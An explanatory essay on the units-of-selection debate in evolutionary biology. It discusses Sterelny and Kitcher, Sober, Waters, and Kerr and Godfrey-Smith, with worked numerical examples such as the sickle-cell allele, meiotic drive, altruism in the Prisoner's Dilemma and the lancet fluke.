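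Biologists assign a fitness to the individual hawk, not only to pairs of birds, even though that fitness depends on which birds it meets. They say that selection on each strategy is frequency-dependent and that other animals are part of an animal's environment. Sterelny and Kitcher argue that if this is acceptable for hawks, it should be acceptable for S, which also does well with the other type and badly with its own.

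A hawk and a dove leave the same contest with different payoffs and then separate, but an S and an A in the same child always share a payoff, because the child lives or dies with both. This shared fate is the best reason for thinking that the child is an interactor and that a pair of contestants is not. It does not show that S lacks a fitness of its own. Two rock climbers on one rope may also share a fate, and each climber's chances still depend on who the other one is. The comparison with hawks and doves shows that dependence on a partner is no objection to a gene-level description. It leaves open whether a description of the child adds a fact about shared fate that the gene-level description hides.

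Averages also hide the selection that continues at equilibrium. Once S is at 11.1%, the alleles have equal average fitness and their frequencies stop changing, but out of every 10,000 newborns about 790 with AA and 99 with SS still die before they can have children. A genic selectionist can describe this selection by treating the two allelic environments separately. S is fitter than A beside an A (1 to 0.9), and A is fitter than S beside an S (1 to 0.2), so selection continues in both environments and its effects cancel. The gene-level description should therefore include the first two columns of the table as well as the averages.

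But those two columns are the genotype fitnesses rearranged. A critic will say that everything in the gene-level account comes from the account of organisms, and Lloyd says something like this about gene-level models generally. Sterelny and Kitcher can reply that two accounts of the same process ought to contain the same information. The table supports their claim that the gene-level account is adequate, since it includes everything in the genotype model. The critic is probably right about the separate question of how biologists get the numbers, because doctors learn the figure of 0.2 by studying sick children.

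### Sober's demand and the dark moths

Sober's objection rested on a general principle about causes. In *The Nature of Selection* (1984) he argued that a property causes success only if it raises fitness in some relevant contexts and lowers it in none. On this kind of view, smoking causes lung cancer only if it protects no group of people from the disease. The S allele fails this test because it raises fitness in a child whose other allele is A and lowers it in a child whose other allele is S. Sober would therefore deny that there is selection for or against S.

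Sterelny and Kitcher answer that Sober's test would also rule out ordinary selection on organisms, using the textbook example of the dark form of the peppered moth. Dark moths did well in industrial districts because soot had blackened the trees on which they rested, but few woods are uniformly black. In a hypothetical wood, nine trunks in ten are black and the rest are pale. On black trunks, 60% of dark moths and 40% of pale ones survive; on pale trunks, the figures are 30% and 70%. If the moths settle at random, 57% of the dark ones and 43% of the pale ones survive overall. Biologists would say that selection in this wood favours dark wings. By Sober's test, however, dark wings are not a cause of success there, because they make a moth easier to see on one tree in ten.

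Sober could respond by dividing the wood. There is selection for dark wings on the black trunks and against them on the pale ones, and each case passes the test. This seems reasonable, but Sterelny and Kitcher say the same about the S allele, with selection for it when it is paired with A and against it when it is paired with another S. If it is legitimate to divide a wood by the colour of its trunks, it is hard to see why we may not divide a population of alleles according to their partners.

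The moth example therefore shows that Sober's test is either too strict or easy for genes to pass, but not that an average over mixed contexts always identifies a cause. The two kinds of trunk could have had quite different effects and still produced the same 57% average. To know how selection acts in the wood, we have to look at each kind of trunk separately. A genic selectionist who relied only on the 0.84 for S would make the mistake that Sober and Lewontin objected to. Sterelny and Kitcher avoid it in the sickle-cell case, but they do not give a general account of which divisions are legitimate. Waters tried to supply one three years later.

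### Does "always available" mean "more basic"?

Sterelny and Kitcher say that the chief merit of the gene-level description is its generality. Selection cannot always be described in terms of organisms, but the gene's-eye view is "apparently" always available. They do not think that the gene-level description is truer than the others.

One kind of breakdown involves the *t* allele, whose success in sperm does not benefit the mouse. Maynard Smith's review gives "selfish" DNA as another example. Much of the DNA in our chromosomes has no obvious function, and some sequences occur in very many copies, whereas an ordinary gene has two. One suggestion, controversial when he wrote, was that some of this DNA lives in cells much as tapeworms live in intestines, and multiplies because the cell contains machinery for copying DNA. If a sequence spreads this way without affecting the body, comparing the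 fitness of organisms cannot explain its spread.

However, a gene-level description is available only where selection acts on genetic differences. Traits that children learn from their parents can also meet Lewontin's conditions for selection. If families with a better way of fishing have more children, there is selection among families, even if there is no allele for that way of fishing. Selection among species for large geographic ranges may also not require genetic differences, if a new species inherits its range from its parent species by starting out in the same place.

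Within that limit, the gene-level description remains available however complicated the genetics becomes, but it becomes harder to use. With two alleles at one locus, a copy of a gene has two possible allelic environments. If its effect also depends on a second locus with two alleles, there are three possible genotypes at that locus and therefore six environments. If the two loci are close together on a chromosome, certain alleles tend to be inherited together, so a biologist cannot work out how common each environment is from the allele frequencies alone. She also has to track the combinations. She can call these facts about the alleles' environments, but at some point it is easier to talk about chromosomes or organisms. Sterelny and Kitcher do not object to this, since they want biologists to use whichever description helps.

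The generality of gene-level description can help in practice, and Sterelny and Kitcher cite inclusive fitness as a case where thinking about genes can prevent confusion. Hamilton's inclusive fitness keeps the focus on the organism. It adds the organism's own offspring to the extra offspring that relatives raise with its help, each scaled by relatedness. People easily get this wrong, for example by counting all of a sister's children instead of only the extra ones. It is simpler to follow a rare allele. My child has a one-in-two chance of carrying my copy, and my full sister's child has a one-in-four chance of carrying the same allele by descent. An extra niece therefore counts as half a child, which is also the figure in Maynard Smith's review.

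The fact that a gene-level description is always available does not make it more correct than other available descriptions. Every English sentence can be written in Morse code, but that does not make Morse code a more correct way to write English. A pluralist cannot argue from availability to truth, because she has already said that the organism-level description of the deer is just as adequate as the gene-level one. If the gene-level description had priority even in that case, her position would be monist genic selectionism. Availability can justify only a practical preference for gene-level descriptions, and even that depends on the task.

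It is also doubtful that only the gene-level description is always available. Sterelny and Kitcher let a gene-level description treat partners, bodies and webs as parts of the environment, and divide that environment as finely as necessary. They are stricter about organism-level description, which on their account fails as soon as something other than the organisms' fitness affects the result. If a biologist describing mice may also record how each mouse's sperm divide between *t* and the normal allele, then the *t* allele is no longer a counterexample. Kerr and Godfrey-Smith later built a collective-level description in this way. The asymmetry between genes and organisms may come partly from the looser rules applied to gene-level descriptions.

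## Waters's case for real causes without a uniquely correct level

Sober answered Sterelny and Kitcher in 1990. He thought they had misunderstood what biologists want to know about units of selection and had wrongly criticized his account. They replied the same year with Waters, who had developed a similar view in his doctoral dissertation in the mid-1980s.

In *The Illusory Riches of Sober's Monism* (1990), Kitcher, Sterelny and Waters held that under pluralism, whether groups are ever selected in nature remains an empirical question rather than a matter of taste, even if a gene-level description is always available. They argued that a biologist can ask whether any real process fits a model of group selection, and find the answer, "entirely within the genic point of view". For example, she can check whether an allele's success depends on the kind of group its carriers live in. They thought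 there was no further fact about which description picks out the real unit of selection, and they advised philosophers and biologists to move on to "more serious projects".

The joint reply shows that a pluralist can still learn from fieldwork, but it doesn't explain how two descriptions that name different causes can both be right. Waters took up this problem a year later.

### Two assumptions about selection

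In *Tempered Realism about the Force of Selection*, Waters (1991) accepts, as his opponents do, the Darwinian view that selection is a real cause of evolutionary change, which he calls a force. But he thinks the arguments over genes and groups depend on two further assumptions, both of them false.

The first assumption is that every selection process has one correct list of selective forces, with one correct level for each. For the *t* allele in mice, a monist would list three forces, one each at the level of alleles, mice and groups.

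The second is that a selective force must satisfy a "Pareto-style" condition, which requires a cause to raise the probability of its effect in at least one background context and lower it in none. Sober used this kind of test against the S allele. The condition is named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto, known for the idea of a change that makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off.

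Some philosophers preferred a stricter rule. Gifford describes Sober's account as requiring unanimity, meaning that a cause must raise the probability of its effect in every causal context. Suppose thick fur helps hares survive in cold valleys and makes no difference in mild ones. Thick fur then satisfies the Pareto-style condition but not unanimity. If one valley is also so warm that thick-furred hares overheat, thick fur satisfies neither condition.

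The warm valley is a problem for both rules, just as the pale trunks in the moths' wood were. If thick-furred hares did much better across the whole range, biologists would still say that selection favoured thick fur. Geneticists have long studied such populations. Waters cites Howard Levene's 1953 model of a population with more than one ecological niche, where a type can do well in one niche and badly in another.

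A defender of the condition can treat the warm valley as a separate case, just as Sober could have divided the wood. But the cold valleys have sunny slopes with sheltered hollows, and the condition doesn't specify when to stop dividing, so a biologist could continue until each hare had its own context.

Like the S allele, the genotype with one S and one A allele helps in some contexts and harms in others. It protects people against malaria, but where there is no malaria they gain nothing and run a slightly higher risk of certain complications, for instance at high altitude. If Sober wants to keep the genotype as a cause, he has to consider malarial regions separately. He then needs a reason why a biologist may divide people by region but may not divide alleles by the allele they are paired with.

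Rejecting the Pareto-style condition does not prove that the S allele is a cause. It removes one argument that the allele is not.

### Moving the line

Waters's argument against the first assumption concerns the line between what selection acts on and its environment. When a child in a region with malaria has one S allele and one A allele, a biologist who works with genotypes treats the pair of alleles as what selection acts on, and everything else, including the mosquitoes and the food, as its environment. The biologist defines the genotype's fitness as the pair's chance of surviving.

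Moving the line so that only S remains on the first side places the A allele in the environment with the mosquitoes. The child's body works exactly as before and the chance of survival is unchanged, but that chance is now the fitness of S in an environment that contains A. Waters insists that the two fitnesses differ in meaning even when they are equal in size, because one is a propensity of a gene pair and the other of a single gene in a more inclusive environment.

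The genotype-level cause has become a gene-level cause, although nothing in the child has changed. S and A together still protect the child against malaria. One biologist attributes the protection to the pair, and the other attributes it to S in the presence of A. If they counted the pair, S and A as three separate causes, they would count the same protection more than once.

The *t* allele is a harder test because the monist finds selection at three levels there. Waters gives a recipe for a purely gene-level account. The biologist begins with the allele's partner, then adds the sex of the mouse, and then adds the condition of the group. For a copy of *t*, the important environments are these:

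| Environment of the copy | What happens to it | What a monist calls this |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Beside a normal allele, in a male | It gets into over 80% of the sperm | Selection among alleles |
| Beside another *t*, in a male | It leaves no copies, because the male is sterile | Selection among mice |
| In a female whose group has a fertile male | It has an even chance of entering each egg | No selection |
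| In a female whose group has only sterile males | It leaves no copies, and the group dies out | Selection among groups |

To get the overall fitness of *t*, the biologist averages its success over these environments, giving more weight to the common ones. This replaces three levels of selection with one level and several environments. But Waters points out that a gene-level biologist, like a believer in group selection, still has to find out whether females get trapped among sterile males, as in the last row. A gene-level model that left out that row would predict too many copies of *t*, just as a model with no group extinction would.

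The recipe also partly supplies the general rule that Sterelny and Kitcher lacked. A gene-level biologist should divide an allele's environment wherever the selective pressure on the allele differs. Waters suggested in 1991 that biologists could find those places with a criterion that Lloyd had designed for interactors. Roughly, the criterion picks out a level at which differences in fitness add up in a way that they do not at any lower level. Lloyd objects that borrowing it brings Waters back into the dispute over interactors that he and his co-authors had dismissed.

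She has a point against the joint reply's dismissal. If biologists need a method for finding out whether groups make a difference, arguing about that method is not muddled metaphysics. But her point is weaker against the 1991 paper, where Waters needs to claim only that biologists can report their findings with either line.

### What is left of realism

Waters's realism is "tempered" because he thinks selection is a real force, which can be described falsely, but denies that there is a uniquely correct list of its causes. On his view, once a biologist has decided what counts as the entity and what counts as its environment, how the entity fares is a matter of fact, but the facts don't determine where she must draw that line. He concludes that accounts at different levels can correctly describe the causes of the same selection process.

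Suppose two people walk towards each other along the deck of a moving ship. Both are moving at walking pace relative to the deck, but one may be moving faster than the other relative to the shore. Someone can be mistaken about either person's speed relative to the deck or the shore, even though neither is the one correct reference point.

Sterelny and Kitcher concluded that "targets of selection" do not exist. Lloyd notes that Waters may disagree, since he thinks of selection as a force acting on a target. On his account the target is real, but what it is depends on where one draws the line. Some critics doubt that a realist can say this, but it is at least more moderate than denying that there are targets.

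Waters's positive case has a gap, however. He could "see no basis" for concluding that the gene-level account of the *t* allele misrepresents the causes, which leaves the monist to show that it does. But a monist can reply that the account may give correct numbers without identifying causes. Because Waters had rejected the Pareto-style condition, he needed another way to tell causes from mere correlates.

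### Woodward's test

Waters takes his account of causation from the philosopher James Woodward, who explains it in terms of interventions. Roughly, one variable causes another if an intervention that changes the first would change the second, at least in some circumstances. The intervention must not affect the second variable except through the first.

A barometer illustrates the test. Its needle drops before a storm, so its position is a good predictor of the weather. But pushing the needle down would not bring on a storm, whereas lowering the air pressure over the whole region would change the weather. Air pressure is therefore a cause of the storm, while the needle's position only helps predict it. It does not matter that nobody can lower the pressure, because the test concerns what would happen if someone did.

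A cause can pass Woodward's test even if the direction of its effect depends on context. Replacing an A allele with an S raises a child's chance of survival if the other allele is A and lowers it if the other allele is S. The replacement changes the chance of survival in both cases, so the allele passes the test.

In *Why Genic and Multilevel Selection Theories Are Here to Stay* (2005), Waters applies the test to Sober's distinction between selection *of* and selection *for*. The marble toy sorts small gray marbles from large white ones. Sober would say there is selection *of* gray marbles but selection *for* small size. A small gray marble painted white still falls through the holes, but a large gray marble stays on top. Size is therefore a true cause of where a marble ends up, and colour is what Waters calls a pseudocause.

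Waters thinks that Sober's distinction is sound but does not help to choose between levels. Replacing an A allele with an S also changes the genotype, and nobody can change the genotype without changing at least one of its two alleles. So if the genotype passes the test in this case, the allele passes too, and it makes no sense to say that the true cause is at the higher level and not at the lower one.

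With groups, biologists can often change the two variables separately. In the earlier example, an altruist in group A left 3 young. If it were moved to group B, it would leave 1, and if it stayed in group A but became selfish, it would leave 4. Changing one animal out of a hundred hardly alters the make-up of a group. The make-up of the group and the trait of the individual therefore both pass the test for being a cause. Both models can include both causes, since the first biologist counts the make-up of the group as part of the group's fitness and the second counts it as part of the individual's environment.

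Waters says that competing models "parse" the same causes differently. The same higher-level and lower-level factors make a difference in each model, but the models group them under different headings. He does not think every parsing is equally convenient. According to Lloyd, Dunn and colleagues, he admitted in 2005 that practical considerations favour multilevel models over gene-level ones.

### Can redrawing the environment make anything a cause?

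If a biologist is free to include anything in an allele's environment, it might seem that she can make any variable look like a cause of selection. Suppose an allele N has no effect but lies so close to S on the chromosome that people usually inherit the two together. Where S is rare and malaria is common, people with N will survive better on average than people without it. A gene-level biologist could calculate a high fitness for N, and even separate fitnesses for N with and without S nearby.

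N is not a cause of survival by Woodward's test, because replacing it with its alternative while holding everything else fixed, including S, changes no individual's chance of survival in any environment. Redrawing the line between a thing and its environment can move a factor from the thing to the environment, but it can't give an inert factor an effect. A high average for N is therefore not evidence that N causes survival, just as the correlation between a barometer's needle and storms is not evidence that the needle causes storms.

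The objection is harder to answer when the variable does have an effect. When a wolf chases a deer, for example, the condition of the deer's left legs matters a great deal. A biologist could therefore treat the right half of the deer as part of the left half's environment and describe the selection of left halves. The left half passes Woodward's test, yet no one thinks half-deer are a level of selection. So the test can show that an allele is a cause, but passing it is not enough to show that the gene level is a sensible one.

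In *Pluralism without Genic Causes?*, Lloyd, Dunn and colleagues (2005) raise a related objection. They say that renaming "interactors" as "causal interplay in the environment" only changes the labels. Two equally accurate models that represented different causal interactions would support a much more interesting pluralism, but Waters does not claim to have found such models. On their most charitable reading, his parsing falls between these two cases. The gene-level model draws a boundary between the two alleles of a pair and the genotype model does not, but both contain the same causal information. They conclude that this difference is too weak to support a robust pluralism, partly because they think gene-level models always derive from higher-level ones.

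Waters can accept much of this. He never claimed that there were extra causes, and a view on which two models represent the same causes will look weak to someone who wanted them to represent different ones. But he needs to explain why a boundary between two alleles is better than a boundary down the middle of a deer.

Waters's best available explanation is that alleles vary separately, unlike the halves of a deer. A copy of S may be paired with A in one child and with another S in that child's brother, so biologists can compare how S does with each partner. The left half of a fast deer always comes with the right half of the same deer, and the two are not recombined with other halves in the next generation. Waters says that the debate over levels is about "useful ways to parse and disentangle causes", and dividing a genotype into alleles disentangles causes in a way that dividing a deer into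 halves does not.

Waters can also rank causes that pass the test. *Causal selection in context* (2025) describes several properties that philosophers use to do this, including specificity, which Waters proposed in 2007. A highly specific cause has several possible states, each of which produces one distinct effect, or nearly so. The tuning dial of an old radio is a more specific cause of what we hear than the power switch, because each position of the dial brings in a different station. Another property is stability, which a cause has if its effect stays much the same when the background changes. These are general ways in which causal relationships differ, so a scientist can use them to choose between causes without just following her own interests.

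Ranking causes by stability might restore the uniquely correct level that Waters denied. A monist will say that the genotype is a more stable cause of survival than the S allele, whose effect reverses when its partner changes. But the monist has to assume that the partner belongs to the background when we judge the allele. If the biologist specifies the partner, the effect of S beside A is exactly as stable as the effect of the pair, because it is the same effect. Waters can reply that the monist's ranking depends on the same choice about where to draw the line.

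## Kerr and Godfrey-Smith's translation between individual and group descriptions

Waters argued, case by case, that a biologist can reclassify a factor from part of an entity to part of its environment without misdescribing the causes of selection. In *Individualist and Multi-level Perspectives on Selection in Structured Populations*, Kerr and Godfrey-Smith (2002) gave a general method for calculating the parameters of a group-level model from those of an individual-level model, and vice versa.

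Kerr and Godfrey-Smith's equations apply to any lower-level entities ("particles") that come together in groups ("collectives"), such as animals in a herd or alleles in a pair. A particle-level description assigns fitness only to the particles and treats the collective as part of their environment. They call such a description "contextual", or "individualist" if the particles are organisms. A collective-level description assigns fitness to the collectives and also records how the different types of particle share each collective's output.

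### The equations

The model has an infinite population with two types of individual, A and B. In each generation the individuals gather in groups of *n*. Each individual then copies itself a number of times that depends on its type and on the number of A's in its group. The parents die, the groups dissolve, and the copies form the groups of the next generation.

Take a group with *i* A's and *n* − *i* B's. The particle-level description uses two numbers for it:

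- αᵢ is the number of copies that each A can expect to leave.
- βᵢ is the number of copies that each B can expect to leave.

The collective-level description also uses two numbers:

- πᵢ is the total number of copies that the group leaves.
- φᵢ is the fraction of those copies that are A's.

The A's leave *i*αᵢ copies between them and the B's leave (*n* − *i*)βᵢ, so

πᵢ = *i*αᵢ + (*n* − *i*)βᵢ

φᵢ = *i*αᵢ / πᵢ

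To go the other way, we start with the φᵢπᵢ copies that the A's leave together and divide them equally among the *i* A's. The B's divide what remains:

αᵢ = φᵢπᵢ / *i*

βᵢ = (1 − φᵢ)πᵢ / (*n* − *i*)

We can check the translation with group A from the beginning, in which 80 altruists left 3 young each and 20 selfish individuals left 4 each. This makes π₈₀ 320 and φ₈₀ 240/320, or 75%. In the other direction, if the group left 320 young and three-quarters of them were altruists, then each of the 80 altruists left 240/80 = 3 and each of the 20 selfish individuals left 80/20 = 4.

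A group without A's has no α₀, and a group without B's has no βₙ. For groups of two, the particle-level description therefore consists of the four numbers α₁, α₂, β₀ and β₁. The collective-level description also has four, namely π₀, π₁, π₂ and φ₁, because φ₀ can only be 0 and φ₂ can only be 1. The two descriptions contain the same information, except in the trivial case where a group leaves no copies and φ has no value because there is no output to divide.

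The algebra is easy, and Kerr and Godfrey-Smith themselves call it trivial. Because π counts the individuals that a group produces, the equations do not cover what biologists call MLS2, in which a group's fitness is the number of new groups it founds.

### Why group frequencies matter

The fitnesses describe what happens after groups have formed. To predict how the population will change, a biologist also needs to know how common each kind of group is.

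The Prisoner's Dilemma shows why. In this game two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets more by defecting, whatever the other does, but two cooperators get more than two defectors. Kerr and Godfrey-Smith use the payoffs from Robert Axelrod's computer tournament and treat them as numbers of offspring. Let A's be cooperators and B's be defectors:

| | Beside a cooperator | Beside a defector |
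| --- | --- | --- |
| A cooperator leaves | α₂ = 3 | α₁ = 0 |
| A defector leaves | β₁ = 5 | β₀ = 1 |

Two defectors leave 2 offspring between them, so π₀ = 2. A mixed pair leaves 0 + 5, so π₁ = 5, and two cooperators leave 3 + 3, so π₂ = 6. The cooperator in a mixed pair produces none of the pair's offspring, so φ₁ = 0.

Suppose half the population cooperates and pairs form at random. Out of 100 pairs, about 25 will have two cooperators, 50 will be mixed and 25 will have two defectors.

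In the particle-level description, 50 of the 100 cooperators have a cooperating partner and leave 3 offspring each, which makes 150. The other 50 leave none. Of the 100 defectors, 50 leave 5 each and 50 leave 1 each, which makes 300. Cooperators are therefore 150 out of 450 in the next generation, or one third.

In the collective-level description, the 25 cooperating pairs leave 6 offspring each, for a total of 150 cooperators. The 50 mixed pairs leave 5 each and the 25 defecting pairs leave 2 each, for a total of 300 defectors. Cooperators again make up one third of the offspring.

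With the same payoffs and starting frequency, the outcome depends on how the pairs form. If cooperators pair only with cooperators, the 50 cooperating pairs produce 300 offspring in total and the 50 defecting pairs produce 100, so cooperators rise from half to three quarters of the population. If every pair is mixed, cooperators die out in one generation.

In general, let *fᵢ* be the fraction of groups that have *i* A's, and let *w* be the average number of copies an individual leaves, so that an average group leaves *nw*. The frequency of A in the next generation is then

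*p*′ = Σ *fᵢ*(*i*/*n*)αᵢ / *w* (particle-level)

*p*′ = Σ *fᵢ*φᵢπᵢ / *nw* (collective-level)

where Σ means that we add up the terms for every kind of group. These formulas predict only one generation ahead. To go further, the biologist needs a rule that gives the new group frequencies from the new frequency of A. If pairs always form at random and *p* is the frequency of A, the three kinds of pair have frequencies (1 − *p*)², 2*p*(1 − *p*) and *p*². In the example, random pairing in the second generation would reduce cooperators from 33% to about 18%.

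Neither description supplies this rule, which has to come from the biology of the species. Lion, Jansen and Day, in *Evolution in structured populations*, warn of the mistakes that come from leaving it out. If animals settle close to where they were born, their neighbours will often be relatives, which should favour altruism, but these relatives also compete with one another for food and space, and this can cancel the advantage. A biologist who assumes that neighbours are related, without modelling how they came to be neighbours, will miss the competition.

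### What each description makes easy to see

Kerr and Godfrey-Smith argue that it is useful to have both descriptions, even if they contain the same information, because some facts are much easier to see in one than in the other. Their main example is altruism.

In *Unto Others*, Sober and Wilson define altruism as behaviour that lowers an individual's fitness relative to the rest of its group but raises the fitness of the group. In the collective-level description, A's are altruists if they meet two short conditions:

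- φᵢ < *i*/*n* in every mixed group (A's get less than their proportional share of the output)
- πᵢ₊₁ > πᵢ (a group with one more A has a greater output)

Cooperators in the Prisoner's Dilemma meet both conditions, since the cooperator in a mixed pair gets none of the pair's output instead of half, and a pair's output rises from 2 to 5 to 6 as the number of cooperators goes from zero to two. The first condition is just as short in the particle-level description: αᵢ < βᵢ. The second becomes (*i* + 1)αᵢ₊₁ + (*n* − *i* − 1)βᵢ₊₁ > *i*αᵢ + (*n* − *i*)βᵢ, which is hard to check at a glance.

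Other biologists have defined altruism in a way that suits the particle-level description better. Marcy Uyenoyama and Marcus Feldman also required A's to do worse than B's in the same group, but instead of a condition on the group's output, they required every individual, A or B, to do better with more A's around it. The definitions disagree if, for example, an animal gives up 3 offspring so that its partner can have 1 more. This animal is an altruist by Uyenoyama and Feldman's definition, because any individual does better with such a partner, but not by Sober and Wilson's, because it reduces the pair's output by 2.

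Knowing that a trait is altruistic in Sober and Wilson's sense does not tell us whether it will spread. Kerr and Godfrey-Smith invented a bicycle contest to show this. Two riders on a tandem share a prize of $20 if they finish in time. An investor (A) spends $1 on special shoes, while a "sneaker" (B) rides in ordinary ones. The pair has no chance of winning without special shoes, an even chance if one rider has them, and is certain to win if both do. If we treat dollars as offspring, the contest compares with the Prisoner's Dilemma like this:

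| | Prisoner's Dilemma | Bicycle contest |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A beside B, A beside A (α₁, α₂) | 0, 3 | 4, 9 |
| B beside B, B beside A (β₀, β₁) | 1, 5 | 0, 5 |
| Output of pairs with no, one and two A's (π₀, π₁, π₂) | 2, 5, 6 | 0, 9, 18 |
| A's share in a mixed pair (φ₁) | 0 | 44% |
| A's frequency after one round of random pairing, starting from 50% | 33% | 72% |

In both games, an A gets less than half of a mixed pair's output, and pairs with more A's produce more. A's are therefore altruists in both games, although the A's in one game (cooperators) decline and those in the other (investors) spread.

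The particle-level description shows why. If you are the last to join a group and *i* of its other *n* − 1 members are A's, joining as an A gives the group *i* + 1 A's and gives you αᵢ₊₁, while joining as a B leaves it with *i* A's and gives you βᵢ. So the better choice depends on whether αᵢ₊₁ or βᵢ is larger. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, joining as a B is better whether your partner is a defector (1 against 0) or a cooperator (5 against 3). On the tandem, joining as an A is better whether your partner is a sneaker (4 against 0) or an investor (9 against 5).

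Kerr and Godfrey-Smith prove a general result of this kind, which they name after Carlo Matessi and Suresh Jayakar, who published a version in 1976. If groups form at random and αᵢ₊₁ is less than βᵢ for every *i*, B will spread when it is rare, take over the population and resist invasion by A. If αᵢ₊₁ is greater than βᵢ for every *i*, A will do the same against B.

The proof depends on the fact that under random grouping A's and B's have the same companions on average. For pairs, the average fitness of A minus the average fitness of B is

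(1 − *p*)(α₁ − β₀) + *p*(α₂ − β₁)

because a partner is a B with probability 1 − *p* and an A with probability *p*. Larger groups have one such term for each possible number of A's among the companions. If the differences in brackets are all negative, the sum is negative whatever *p* is, so A declines until it is gone. If they are all positive, A increases until B is gone. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with *p* at one half, the sum is ½(−1) + ½(−2) = −1.5, which is the difference between the cooperators' average of 1.5 and the defectors' average of 3.

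David Sloan Wilson had called the two kinds of altruist strong and weak. A strong altruist, like the cooperator, would do better by being selfish. A weak altruist, like the investor, benefits from its own behaviour but benefits its companions more. Some biologists don't count weak altruism as altruism, but the definition in *Unto Others* covers both. The difference between them determines which type wins under random grouping.

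The result no longer holds if the pairs do not form at random. In the example where cooperators paired only with each other, they rose to three quarters, even though every comparison of αᵢ₊₁ with βᵢ favours defection.

### Meiotic drive

Geneticists had used a collective-level description for decades without thinking of it as one. In a standard population genetics model, each genotype, which is a group of two alleles, has a fitness, and a heterozygote passes on its two alleles equally often. In the notation above, the genotype fitnesses are π₀, π₁ and π₂, and equal transmission means φ₁ = ½. David Sloan Wilson had pointed this out to argue that biologists should be just as willing to assign fitness to groups of animals. Kerr and Godfrey-Smith agree but add, as Sterelny and Kitcher had, that geneticists can just as well assign fitness to single alleles.

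In meiotic drive an allele gets into more than half of a heterozygote's sex cells, as *t* does in male mice. Suppose B is such an allele, A is its normal rival, and B, unlike *t*, has the same effect in both sexes. An AA organism passes on 10 gene copies, an AB organism 8 and a BB organism 2. B gets three quarters of the copies from heterozygotes, so A's share, φ₁, is one quarter. A is an altruist by Sober and Wilson's definition, because it gets less than half of a heterozygote's output and organisms with more copies of it have a greater output.

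The particle-level numbers are α₂ = 5, α₁ = 2, β₁ = 6 and β₀ = 1. An A does better than a B when its partner is a B (2 against 1) but worse when its partner is an A (5 against 6). Under random mating, each allele therefore spreads when rare, and the population settles at equal frequencies of the two. The hawk-dove game has the same pattern. If transmission were fair, α₁ and β₁ would both be 4, so an A would do better than a B with either partner, and B would disappear.

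Here B lowers its organism's output but takes more than half of that output. The collective-level description separates these two effects, while the particle-level description combines them and shows where the population will end up. An organism-level description can cover the *t* allele too if it records φ as well as π.

Meiotic drive also bears on Waters's claim that the fitness of a genotype and the fitness of an allele in that genotype differ in meaning. In the sickle-cell case, where fitness was measured by survival, the two had the same value. Here the heterozygote's fitness is 8, while its two alleles have fitnesses of 2 and 6, because an allele's fitness in context depends on both the pair's total output and the allele's share of it.

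### The brain worm

Sober and Wilson had used a parasite, the lancet fluke *Dicrocoelium dendriticum*, as an example of group selection. Adult flukes live in the livers of cows and sheep, which pass the flukes' eggs in their dung. A land snail eats some of the eggs, and the parasites multiply asexually inside it and leave in its slime. An ant then eats a batch of them. One of these, the brain worm, forms a cyst in the ant's brain, which makes the ant climb to the tip of a blade of grass. A cow or sheep is then more likely to swallow the ant and its parasites, but the brain worm itself dies.

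Kerr and Godfrey-Smith simplify the life cycle. Every snail eats three eggs at random, each parasite doubles, and one ant eats all six parasites. Altruists (A) will form the cyst, and selfish parasites (B) won't. If the ant contains no altruist, each parasite has a 10% chance of reaching a cow or sheep. If the ant contains at least one altruist, a randomly chosen altruist dies and the other five parasites are certain to reach a cow or sheep. An altruist's average fitness in an ant with *i* altruists is therefore (*i* − 1)/*i*, which is 0 if it is the only altruist, 1/2 if there are two and 5/6 if there are six. A selfish parasite has a fitness of 1 if the ant contains an altruist and 0.1 if not.

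If ants ate parasites in random groups of six, altruists would die out. A lone altruist gets 0, while a parasite in an all-selfish ant gets 0.1. An altruist that joins other altruists always gets less than 1.

But the doubling in the snail means that an ant always contains an even number of altruists. A rare altruist has its twin with it, so it gets at least 1/2, which is much better than 0.1. Altruists therefore spread when they are rare, but they do not take over, because in a population of altruists each member of a rare selfish pair gets 1 while the altruists get 5/6.

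We can also measure fitness earlier, while the three parasites are still in the snail, by counting how many of each one's two offspring reach a cow or sheep. An altruist then has a fitness of 1 if it is the only one in the snail, 3/2 if there are two and 5/3 if there are three. A selfish parasite has a fitness of 0.2 in a snail without altruists and 2 otherwise. Because snails do eat eggs at random, we can use the last-member comparison again. A parasite does better as an altruist if both of its companions are selfish (1 against 0.2) and worse if either is an altruist. With these numbers the population settles at about 40% altruists.

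So even a biologist who assigns fitness only to individuals can choose when to count them. If she counts the parasites in the ant, reproduction in the snail puts altruists together and so changes which groups form, but if she counts them in the snail, the groups form at random and reproduction changes the fitnesses.

The collective-level description shows why altruists beyond the first add nothing. An ant without an altruist gets an average of 0.6 parasites into a cow or sheep, while an ant with one or more altruists gets exactly 5 there. Strictly, the brain worm therefore narrowly fails the condition that output must rise with every additional altruist, though it would be pedantic to refuse to call it altruistic for that reason.

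### Gestalt-switching pluralism

Other pluralists, Lee Dugatkin and Kern Reeve in 1994 and Sterelny in 1996, had already argued that individual-level and group-level models of altruism are interchangeable and that a biologist can pick whichever suits the case. Kerr and Godfrey-Smith agree, but think it is often better to use both on the same case and move back and forth between them. They call this "gestalt-switching pluralism", after the switch in perception people experience when looking at a drawing such as the Necker cube.

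Tit for Tat is a good example for applying Kerr and Godfrey-Smith's translation. Someone who plays this strategy in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's previous move. With Axelrod's payoffs and ten rounds, two Tit for Tat players get 30 points each, and two players who always defect get 10 each. If the two types meet, the Tit for Tat player gets 9 and the defector gets 14.

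Sober and Wilson explained the success of Tit for Tat in terms of groups. Two Tit for Tat players have a combined output of 60, far more than the 23 of a mixed pair or the 20 of two defectors. In a mixed pair, the Tit for Tat player does worse than its partner but still gets 39% of the output, whereas a player that always cooperated would get nothing. By retaliating, it keeps the difference within the pair small enough that the difference between pairs can outweigh it.

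This explains how Tit for Tat can do well, but the individual description makes it easier to see when it will. Tit for Tat does slightly worse than defecting when the partner is a defector (9 against 10) and much better when the partner plays Tit for Tat (30 against 14). If pairs form at random, a few Tit for Tat players in a population of defectors will therefore die out, but with these numbers Tit for Tat will take over once it exceeds 1/17 of the population. To get past that threshold, the first Tit for Tat players must meet each other more often than they would by chance.

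None of this settles whether selection among pairs caused Tit for Tat to spread. Kerr and Godfrey-Smith decline to judge whether group selection is a causal force. They ask how a model that gives fitness to groups relates to one that gives it only to individuals, and what we gain or lose by choosing either, instead of asking what group selection is and when it happens. Their answer is compatible with several views about causes.

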